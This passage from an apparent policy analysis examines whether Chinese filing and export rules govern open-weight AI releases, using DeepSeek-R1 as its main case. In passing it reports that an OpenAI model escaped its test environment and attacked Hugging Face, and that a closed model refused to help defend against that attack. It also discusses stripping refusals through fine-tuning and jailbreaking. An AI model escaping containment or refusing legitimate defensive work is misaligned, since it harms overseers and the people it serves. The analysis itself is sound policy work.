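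The proposal would fail if officials reviewed a model and cleared it for open release, and outsiders then turned it into something Huang's list is meant to keep off the internet. They might need only some cheap retraining to remove its refusals, or better software tools around it. A useful review would therefore have to test the model as an attacker would have it, without the developer's filters and after an attempt to strip out its safety training. Asking questions through a test account, as officials do with a chatbot, would tell them little about what an attacker could do with the model.

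## The case for caution by developers and the case for open release

A model's developers are best placed to test it for weaknesses before release, because they have the weights, know what went into the training data, and can retrain the model if they find problems. Some therefore argue that a lab must release its models in stages, whatever the state does. Defenders of open release reply that publishing weights is already gradual, because each Chinese model is only slightly more capable than what people could already use.

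### Why a developer should go slowly

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on their safety practices. Among the Chinese labs, Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud division each got a D-minus, and DeepSeek got an F. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, advised all three to publish a full safety framework and to stop leaving the matter to regulators. It said that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The panel included Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, but each panelist's grades are confidential.

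The grades partly reflect how little the companies disclosed. The panel worked mostly from public documents and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and of the three Chinese companies only Zhipu answered its survey. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills in 2025, as Zhang and colleagues note, but did not publish the results. Its risk policy came out six months after the grading. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and no company scored above a C-plus.

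Officials can't do this work, partly because they lack the expertise. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of dispatches from Shanghai's World AI Conference, Paul Triolo explains that a serious evaluation requires partly trained versions of a model, records of its internal activity and an understanding of how safety training changed it. People who build frontier models pick up skills that outside testers can't easily match. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that trains its own models, may be the most capable evaluator in China. But Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect a company's filing. If it can't demand access, the job of checking a frontier model falls to the developer.

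Developers also have to take some precautions before they train a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable defences for an open model, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. A user can still give the model the missing information, however. Safety measures that a company adds later are much weaker. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. An official with a test account sees the model only after the company has paid to train it, when the best time to filter the data has passed.

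The framework is the strongest Chinese statement of the case for caution. Its contributors work for Zhipu, a lab that publishes weights, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specialises in AI safety. They argue that a company should apply a stricter standard to models it plans to publish than to models it plans to host. Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, but once one skilled team uploads the altered copy, people without that skill can download it. An ability that a company could safely offer through its own app, with filters and monitoring, may therefore be too dangerous to publish.

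How dangerous a model is depends partly on other people's defences. A model that finds software flaws does less damage after maintainers have fixed them, so delaying a release to give defenders a head start can make it acceptable. For models in this middle range, Tse and colleagues recommend a restricted or staged release. The company might give vetted researchers access first, approve individual downloads, or host the model while it decides whether to release the weights. Zhipu says it staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in roughly this way in August 2026. If a model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological weapons, the company should suspend the release.

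Officials also test for their own purposes, and the filing determines when they do it. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Labs also change their models far more often than they file. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the later training, the tools a model can use or the way the company releases it. Under that rule, a company that moves a model from its own app to a public download would have to test again, even if the weights haven't changed.

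This shows that developers can be careful, but not that they want to be. Graylin found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as an obligation to comply with rather than a research priority. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving labs with less computing power for testing, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. In a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. In the West, Anthropic has backed away from a promise to pause unilaterally, and according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned theirs.

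This is a good reason to make some of developers' precautions compulsory, as Zhang and colleagues propose. I don't think it is a reason to stop relying on developers, since nobody else can filter the training data or test every version.

### Open release as a gradual course

As in OpenAI's iterative deployment, Chinese labs publish a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last. These models trail closed American ones that people have already used for months. If each Chinese release adds little to what is available, the series might serve the same purpose as a staged release without any lab holding anything back.

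Open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the gap in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and it has narrowed from the six to ten months measured for most of 2025.

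A country that is behind in AI can also learn from the leader's accidents. Webster credits several Chinese experts with the idea that the Americans would meet new dangers first, and two events in 2026 fit that idea. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. In July, by Triolo's account, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Chinese officials and labs could watch both events before their own models reached that level.

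But a follower can learn only from problems the leader has had. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations, so the world learned much more about what vetted defenders could do with it than about what criminals would do. The more carefully American labs restrict their models, the less others can learn from them about what happens when anyone can download one. Beijing would also have little time to act. Washington imposed its restrictions about two months after the Mythos announcement, so if a Chinese lab can match an American model in four months and Beijing takes as long as Washington did, it would have about two months to spare. AISI adds that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos made.

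The Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that few people have the hardware to misuse the largest models on a threatening scale, and that the one actor that does, the United States, already has stronger models of its own. Webster notes that Anthropic's experts found the vulnerabilities using Mythos and an enormous amount of computing power, and that an attacker with only the model would have neither the experts nor the computers. Tse and colleagues agree that, for the very largest models, the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

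The engineer was talking about threats to China, however, and a criminal gang that attacks a hospital in Brazil does harm without threatening Chinese national security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders once the weights are out. Running a big model for thousands of customers can take millions of dollars' worth of chips, but one attacker can rent a little time on somebody else's. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. A host that notices the attack can ban the customer, who can then look for a less attentive host.

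The risk of a release also depends on what is already available. Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with its own closed frontier model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A defender of open release can fairly say that gpt-oss added little. But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

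The misuse risk of a new open model is also better measured against the strongest model that is already open than against closed models. Operators of closed models can monitor and ban users, so an attacker may get less from a strong closed model than from a weaker open one. DeepSeek's policy uses the strongest open model as the baseline for its lowest tier, and by that measure a new leading open model always adds some risk.

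The strongest argument for open release is probably that outsiders can inspect the model. Researchers can study an open model's internals, repeat the developer's safety tests and attack the model with the tools a criminal would use. Defenders can also use open models. When Hugging Face was dealing with the July attack, a closed American model refused to help with the defence, and GLM-5.2 did the work instead, as Kristy Loke recounts in Graylin and colleagues' collection. But outsiders inspect the weights after publication, when the developer can no longer withhold them. The developer can post a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

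Webster offers the points about lag and hardware as hypotheses about why Beijing hasn't stopped open releases, not as proof that the releases are safe. These points may stop persuading Beijing as the models improve. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, told the South China Morning Post that China may come to share the American conclusion that models as capable as Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially openly (Shen, July 2026).

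### Why the labs publish anyway

The labs have other reasons for publishing weights, most of them commercial. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their models.

Zhipu kept its flagship closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the company's mind, because it showed that a free model could bring fame and then paying customers. Li also said that, for lack of trust, Americans "just don't accept your API" if it comes from a Chinese company, so Zhipu has to be open to enter the American market. Foreign customers matter a great deal because, as Graylin reports, Chinese users pay little for chatbots and text generation.

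The chip shortage is another reason for open release. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing the weights eases the shortage and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to the models, which helps because it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, doubt that the chip shortage is the main reason Chinese labs publish their models. Alibaba has the largest cloud infrastructure in China and publishes the most models, and Meta published weights in America without facing export controls. This is a good objection to treating the shortage as a complete explanation. But Alibaba has also withheld some of its strongest models while startups with few chips published theirs, so the shortage may still explain a lot about why DeepSeek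 or Moonshot publish.

Commercial reasons for open release don't bear directly on safety, since a company can have them for publishing a dangerous model too, but they do suggest how long the openness might last. In March 2024 Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational", and that laggards were the ones who might do it. Moonshot was still mostly closed then. If Yang was right, Chinese labs will lose some of their commercial reason for openness as they catch up, just as the safety argument based on their lag weakens.

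Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to begin restricting releases gradually around late 2028. One restriction they consider is a six-month embargo on publishing a new model's weights, during which companies would sell access to the model. To outsiders this would look much like staged release, but it would make people safer only if someone used the six months to look for problems and could still cancel publication.

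### Where the views part

State checks before launch, a state gate for weights, caution by developers and open release as a gradual course each rest on claims that evidence can test. The disputes come down to these questions:

1. Does the filing cover weights that a lab publishes, or only the services it runs?
2. Does the export registration of October 2026 control the publication of weights?
3. Do officials test for dangerous abilities as well as forbidden content?
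4. Does the filing slow down a lab that releases new models every few weeks?
5. Do labs hold models back on their own initiative?
6. What have independent testers found in the models after release?
7. Which rules apply to products that Chinese companies offer abroad?
8. Who checks a model when a Chinese city government or company runs its own copy?

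## Does the filing cover published weights? The launch of DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek made a new model, R1, available in its chatbot and put the weights online for anyone to download. The filing is meant for products like the chatbot, and it is much less clear that it applied to publishing the weights.

### The launch, day by day

DeepSeek had shown parts of R1 in advance. On 20 November 2024 it released a preview of a lighter version, R1-Lite. In December it released V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, and published the weights. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3's base model a lot of further training on maths, coding and logic problems, with rewards for correct answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, this kind of training raised an experimental predecessor's score on a hard American school maths competition from 15.6% to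 77.9%.

DeepSeek launched its phone app on 15 January 2025. Five days later, it announced R1 and simultaneously released the weights, a technical report, six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and access through its website and API. In the Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the company stressed that it was publishing the weights at the same time as the release. It also let customers train their own models on the API's outputs, which many developers forbid.

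DeepSeek released the R1 weights under the MIT licence instead of the custom terms it had used for V3. The company had found that unusual licences took developers time to understand, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025).

By 27 January the app was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Its description named V3 as the model behind it, and users got R1 by switching on a mode called DeepThink. So R1 reached the public as a new option inside an existing chatbot.

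DeepSeek's incident log records a fault in the website and the API from 21:33 Beijing time the same evening. Shortly after midnight the company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, while existing users could still log in. It announced fixes on 28 January, 31 January and 1 February, and closed the incident on 8 February. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using R1 throughout.

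### What DeepSeek had filed

DeepSeek completed the filing for its chatbot, which Xinhua named among the services filed by the end of March 2025. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records and found that V3 and R1 share a single entry, called "DeepSeek". Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted three DeepSeek registrations across the CAC's two registers by April 2025, compared with 66 for Alibaba and its affiliates. The three might include separate entries for the app and the API, like the two that Baidu made for Ernie, but Trivium doesn't name them.

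None of these accounts gives the date the chatbot passed the heavier generative AI filing. The CAC's records include approval dates, so the date is probably public. DeepSeek had published terms of use for its chat service by November 2024. If officials followed their usual order, the service had its filing number by then, and they had tested a model earlier than R1.

A provider must report changes to its filed information, but the rules don't make clear whether a new model behind the same chatbot, such as R1, is such a change. In practice, it seems not to have been treated as one. Qian found that only a few developers refiled for model updates, all in 2022 and 2023, and that the registry generally doesn't show version updates. This practice doesn't settle what the law requires, since the CAC may not have enforced an existing duty to refile.

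The timing also makes a separate filing unlikely. Qian estimates that the process takes two to five months and notes that a company has to finish a model before submitting it. To complete the process in two months, DeepSeek would have needed a finished R1 by about 20 November 2024, the day it released the R1-Lite preview. Officials could have reviewed R1 faster than usual or informally, but DeepSeek most likely released it to the public under an approval that the CAC had given to a different model.

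### Is a download a service?

The Interim Measures apply only to those who provide AI-generated content to the public in mainland China. Someone who downloads R1 gets files that generate no content until that person runs them. On the face of the Measures, then, uploading weights to a repository isn't a service to the public, and DeepSeek didn't need a filing to do it. If the repository also let mainland visitors chat with the model on its pages, whoever ran the chat would be providing the service.

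The definition of a provider is fairly broad. As quoted by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023), it includes anyone who provides generative AI services through an API or by similar means. "Similar means" seems unlikely to include downloads, because an API gives access to a model the provider is running, whereas DeepSeek doesn't run the copies other people download.

Han Kun reads a related rule more broadly. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, an earlier regulation on software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, require service providers to complete the algorithm filing. Article 19 extends this to "technical supporters" of those services. Han Kun concludes that companies supplying the underlying model have to file, as well as companies running the apps. One could argue that a lab that publishes weights is therefore a technical supporter of every app built on them. But a supplier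 normally knows who its customers are, and DeepSeek has no list of the people who downloaded R1.

Even if the wider reading were right, it would concern only the lighter algorithm filing, which DeepSeek had already done, and would not require officials to test weights before a lab publishes them.

The law does apply to whoever hosts the model next, such as a Shanghai company that downloads R1 and opens a chatbot to the public. Going by how Qian sorts the registry's records, a chatbot that runs R1 unmodified is listed among the applications that deploy someone else's model, which need only registration. If the company fine-tunes R1 first, it counts as having developed a model, and the review takes longer.

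Officials do enforce these rules on hosts, whose services they can find and close. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a guide by the law firm Guantao for companies that want to use DeepSeek, gives examples. In the first half of 2024 the internet regulator in Chongqing found two websites offering generative AI services without completing the security assessment and filing, and ordered them to stop. It shut down a third operator that was offering ChatGPT without an assessment.

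If a small company retrains R1 on a few thousand customer-service conversations and opens a chatbot, the registry counts the result as a new model. DeepSeek changed V3 far more to make R1, yet the registry shows no new entry. The difference is presumably that DeepSeek already had an approved service and the small company doesn't. That makes sense if the aim is to know who is talking to the public, but much less if the aim is to know what a model can do.

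The check on hosts also comes late. Qian saw deployments surge about three months after R1's release and newly developed models surge about six months after. She links these delays to the time reviews take. Officials may have learned a good deal about R1 from those applications, but the weights had already been public for months. Hosts outside mainland China that don't serve its public never had to apply.

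### What DeepSeek published about safety

With no state test of the weights, anyone who wanted to host R1 had to rely on the little that DeepSeek disclosed at launch. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores AI developers on transparency, found in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that at release the company had disclosed no evaluation of R1's risks. DeepSeek also named no outside organisation that had tested the model beforehand, and stated no level of risk that would have stopped the launch.

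The January paper did describe some safety training. In a late stage, DeepSeek rewarded the model for harmless answers as well as helpful ones, and judged its visible reasoning along with the final answer. Stanford CRFM gave credit for this, but not for showing whether it worked, because DeepSeek hadn't published before-and-after results. An undated statement on DeepSeek's website says the company assesses its models' safety and has testers attack them, but it also gives no figures.

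The figures came in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement contains a safety report of about ten pages. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from racial discrimination to drug crime, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. An OpenAI model then sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refused. People also checked a sample and agreed with the model more than 95% of the time.

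| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, model alone | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, model alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |

R1 alone (second-to-last row) had the worst score in the table. With DeepSeek's filter, which the company calls its risk control system, R1 scored slightly better than o1 and Claude. The filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of safety standards, and V3's output determines whether the answer is retracted. The filter runs on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download R1 get the model without it.

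The gap was even wider on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where R1's safety score was 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes much of the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 tended to answer. Reproducing lyrics poses little danger, but on DeepSeek's own questions, R1 without the filter also gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those about illegal activity and 32.5% of those about harm to people.

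The supplement sensibly recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service build a similar filter, but it was published eight months after the weights.

The comparison between DeepSeek's two models also bears on refiling. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 raised the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 25.2% for the model alone, and from 5.3% to 8.5% with the filter. If DeepSeek released R1 under an approval for an earlier model, as seems likely, its chatbot became less safe after officials approved it, at least on DeepSeek's questions. The CAC uses different questions, and R1 could have done better on political content while doing worse on everything else.

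The supplement can't show what DeepSeek knew on launch day. The company took most of its public benchmark scores from a Stanford website in April 2025, so at least part of the work came after the release. It may have run other tests earlier without publishing the results.

The tests also measure whether R1 will answer a harmful question, not how much its answer would help. They would fail a model that gives useless instructions for a weapon and pass one that gives an expert real help with a question that looks innocent. DeepSeek's January 2026 revision of the paper comes closer to addressing how much R1's answers could help. It admits that attackers can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that people can fine-tune a public model to weaken its protections. It rates the safety of the model itself as moderate, about level with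 GPT-4o.

Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, significantly raised the rate of harmful answers from every model DeepSeek tested. Outside testers had been publishing their own results on R1 since soon after its launch.

### How the launch did the four jobs of staged release

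| Job | App and API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limit early exposure | No | No |
| Teach the developer before use is wide | Partly | Barely |
| Keep the power to withdraw | Yes | No |
| Give society time to adapt | A little | A little |

DeepSeek opened R1 to everybody on the first day, and within a week its app was at the top of the American app store. The cap on registrations slowed the growth in users, but DeepSeek imposed it to keep the service running rather than to limit exposure, and existing users kept their access to R1.

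DeepSeek had some chance to learn from users before it released R1's weights in January 2025. It had released the R1-Lite preview two months earlier, and its terms from that November allowed it to analyse users' inputs and the model's outputs, and to use their ratings to improve the service. Stanford CRFM still gave no credit for release stages, because outsiders could only guess at them from old announcements. DeepSeek could use what it learned from R1's own users only in later versions, such as the upgrade of 28 May 2025, which DeepSeek said hallucinated much less.

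DeepSeek could have removed R1 from its app but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded, and the MIT licence gave the company no grounds to object to how they used them.

The last job is the hardest to assess. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which was already available, so people had had time to adjust to what R1 could do, but not to anyone being able to run such a model privately. Publishing the method and weights helped researchers study R1 quickly. But a hospital or bank deciding in February 2025 whether to host it had no risk figures from DeepSeek.

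The filing probably meant that officials had tested DeepSeek's chatbot at some point before R1's release, and it gave them a company to contact if something went wrong with the chatbot. It did none of the four jobs for the published weights.

### V4 and later launches

DeepSeek has since moved a little closer to releasing in steps. In September 2025 it labelled a version of V3.2 as experimental before releasing the final one, and in April 2026 it launched V4 as preview versions. According to DW, the V4 preview allowed DeepSeek to gather feedback from real use before finalising the model. But Alibaba Cloud's list of model licences shows that both V4 models, Pro and Flash, have public weights under the MIT licence, as do V3.1, V3.2 and R1. Because the weights are public, DeepSeek can end these previews only on its own service. Its new risk tiers will first apply to models it launches after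 the policy of December 2026.

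## Does the export registration of October 2026 control the publication of weights?

No Chinese rule clearly applied when DeepSeek uploaded the weights of R1 in January 2025. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export certain AI technologies. This requirement probably covers the publication of weights, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly registered for open releases. The government therefore learns of at least some strong models before their weights go online. But the registration doesn't involve testing them, and under the rules proposed for later, officials would approve open releases more or less automatically.

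### One announcement, two instruments

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. A company may not export a prohibited technology, and it needs a licence to export a restricted one. It can freely export any other technology, as long as it registers the contract. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* translates the commerce ministry's explanation of this system from an earlier revision of the catalogue.

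On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement No. 48, which combines two instruments with different legal force (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026).

The first is a draft in which the ministries propose to add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November, after which the ministries could change any item. The announcement sets no deadline for a final version.

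The second instrument is a registration duty, which took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue does. Before a company exports any technology on the draft list, it has to register on the ministry's online platform, even if the export was already under way on 16 October. So the list already has a legal effect, although the bans and licences attached to it don't. A company must register if:

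- it transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the owner or actual controller of the technology changes to a foreign entity;
- the ministry specifically requires registration, for instance by issuing a notice.

Publishing weights isn't on this list by name.

### Which models the draft covers

The details are in an annex to the announcement. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nan Feng Chuang, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three conditions:

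- its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Training data can also put a model of any size on the list. The ministries would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data", the category that Chinese law protects most strictly because it bears on national security. They would restrict the export of models trained on "important data", the next category down.

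The draft also covers software agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The ministries would restrict the export of technology that can split a job into a chain of 20 or more subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the subtasks. They would also ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities.

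A lab knows how many parameters its model has and how much computing it used, but the model's ranking is harder to determine because it depends on the leaderboard and can change as rivals release new models. Companies must judge for themselves whether the duty applies, so a lab whose model is eighth on one leaderboard and eleventh on another would have to choose one or ask the ministry.

The ministries exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This matters a great deal for Chinese labs, since several of their existing flagships would otherwise meet the test:

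| Model | Condition it meets | Weights | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Size: 2.8 trillion parameters | Public | Excluded |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Size: above 2 trillion | Public | Excluded |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten, though it has only 1.6 trillion parameters | Public | Excluded |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Size: above 2 trillion | Closed | Restricted |

The exclusion applies only to what a lab has published. If Moonshot sold a foreign company an unpublished part of K3's training method, the exclusion presumably wouldn't cover the sale, even though anyone can download K3's weights.

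### A successor to Kimi K3

Suppose Moonshot trains a new model that also has 2.8 trillion parameters. The model meets the size condition on the day Moonshot finishes it. The exclusion can't apply, because nobody outside the company has the weights yet. Moonshot's obligations then depend on how it wants to reach people abroad.

The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained on 16 October how the ministry would treat the main routes once the catalogue is final. The treatment depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In this table, the middle column applies the four registration triggers to these routes, and the right column gives the spokesperson's answers.

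| What Moonshot does | Now | Under the revised catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Nothing | Nothing: this isn't an export of the model's technology |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Unclear | Can get an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Registers | Applies for a licence |
| Publishes the weights | Registers, judging by DeepSeek and MiniMax | Can get an automatic licence |

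Officials grant an automatic licence as a matter of course. The spokesperson said companies could "basically" export as soon as they had reported. The same treatment would cover joint research with foreign partners and work on international standards, and members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help.

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reported on the day of the announcement that the draft restricts models above 2 trillion parameters but excludes earlier open releases and grants future ones an automatic licence.

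Oddly, the last two rows of the table show that the rule is strictest when Moonshot knows its customer and most lenient when it doesn't. If Moonshot wants to install its new model at a German hospital, officials can ask who the customer is and refuse. If Moonshot puts the same files on Hugging Face, anyone can download them, including the hospital and other customers the officials would have refused.

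This makes some sense if the aim is to keep closed technology, and the companies that own it, out of foreign hands while leaving open source alone. It is hard to defend as protection against misuse. The spokesperson justified the item on malicious code by warning that "non-state actors" might obtain such technology and use it against critical systems, but a criminal group could obtain it much more easily from a public download than through a contract with Moonshot.

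The draft's prohibited category could still stop a release. Automatic licences only make sense for restricted technologies, since companies can't get a licence for a prohibited one. Once the catalogue took effect, a lab would therefore break the rules if it published a model trained on core data, or if its published weights counted as technology for generating malicious code.

The ban on malicious-code technology raises the same problem as Huang Li's negative list. Read literally, it would cover most strong coding models, and the ministry's promises to open source would mean very little. The ban therefore probably applies only to special-purpose tools. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that people could already download Zhipu's GLM-5.3 while the hacking items were still proposals.

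### Is publishing weights an export?

The text gives two reasons to think that the registration controls the publication of weights. An open licence such as MIT's lets anyone in the world use the model, which fits the trigger for licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. The spokesperson also put open-sourcing on a list of technology exports that would get automatic licences, which implies that it counts as an export.

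The registration form is a worse fit for open releases because it seems to be designed for contracts. It has fields for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The company generally makes a separate entry for each recipient, but anyone in any country can receive an open release, usually for free.

Companies' actions since then support the broader reading. On 22 October, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) added that MiniMax's registration covers some recently released models and some forthcoming ones, both for open release and for licensing abroad.

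English reports made the registration sound like permission. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, quoted the account as writing that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese sentence is weaker. It says roughly that the companies went through the registration formalities and completed their open releases and overseas licensing, and it does not mention anyone granting them rights.

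A registration is supposed to be a notice, and the announcement contains no approval step, waiting period or grounds for refusal. But the CAC's filing also had none of these on paper, and it became a licence in practice when officials started withholding their acceptance. The wording alone therefore doesn't settle whether the registration controls the publication of weights.

The speed of registration is better evidence. The ministries issued the announcement on a Friday afternoon, and both companies had registered within four working days. The CAC's filing takes about two months on average in Beijing. MiniMax also registered models that it hadn't released yet. Officials can't have examined those models unless MiniMax had already finished them and handed them over, and even then four days would have been very little time.

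This evidence is limited because the account wrote its post to calm people who feared that China was closing its AI industry to the world. It had reason to pick two companies for which things had gone smoothly, and to leave out any company that had waited longer or that officials had talked out of a release. Stan reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax didn't immediately reply to Reuters' questions.

Moonshot's case would be a useful check. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, nearly three weeks after the registration duty took effect. If K3.1 Pro kept more than about 71% of K3's parameters, it was above the 2-trillion line, and Moonshot should have registered on the reading that DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have followed. The CCTV-linked account named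 only those two companies, but it did so the day before K3.1 Pro came out, so the omission of Moonshot is no evidence either way. The announcement doesn't provide for a public list of registrations like the one for the CAC's filings, so an outsider can't simply look up whether Moonshot registered.

Companies may want to register even when they aren't sure they have to, because registering takes little effort and could reassure customers. The founder of a startup that sells AI to businesses abroad told 财联社 that smaller firms had previously had to guess where the legal limits were, and so had held back overseas. An analyst at a brokerage thought that foreign customers, who had been wary of the legal risks of Chinese models, would now trust them more.

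### What officials learn from a registration

If a lab wants to license a closed model to a defence contractor abroad, officials can learn most of what they would want to know from the form, including who is getting the technology, where, and for what purpose. They can then ask questions.

The authorities learn much less from the registration of an open release. They find out which company is about to publish which model, but the rest of the form is nearly empty. The listed fields don't include the results of any safety test, such as how often the model helps with a cyberattack or whether someone can remove its refusals. The thresholds cover models that are large, expensive or highly ranked. That is a reasonable way to find technology worth keeping, but it would miss a small, dangerous biology model.

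The ministry's spokesperson said the registration was meant to find out the demand for exporting these technologies, manage them more scientifically and guard against potential export risks. The ministry never presented it as a safety review. 玉渊谭天 wrote that the rules manage the act of exporting, not the technology itself.

The same post argues, though, that governments could do more. Training a top model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so research institutes and government departments can do it too, and open weights make it easier still. This partly answers the worry that only a leading lab can judge a leading model. It is a good reason to require such a test, but the registration doesn't include one.

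The advance notice that registration provides still has some value. When DeepSeek published R1, officials may have learned about it from the same press release as everyone else. Now the commerce ministry should know beforehand and could call the lab or pass the name on to an agency that can test models, though it may do neither. The benefit also depends on how early companies register, and the announcement requires only that they do so before the export, which could mean the same morning.

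### How the rule took shape

The case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent that became famous in the spring of 2025, helps explain the registration triggers. As 荣 recounts, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for China's state planning agency prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus confirmed that the deal was off. Officials stopped the sale only after the core staff had left and Meta had announced the purchase. Under the new rule, a company in that position would have to register before a foreign buyer took control of a listed technology.

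Weights entered the discussion in early summer. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry had been leading closed-door talks since June about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part, and the planning agency was involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China, much as some legal scholars had proposed in May.

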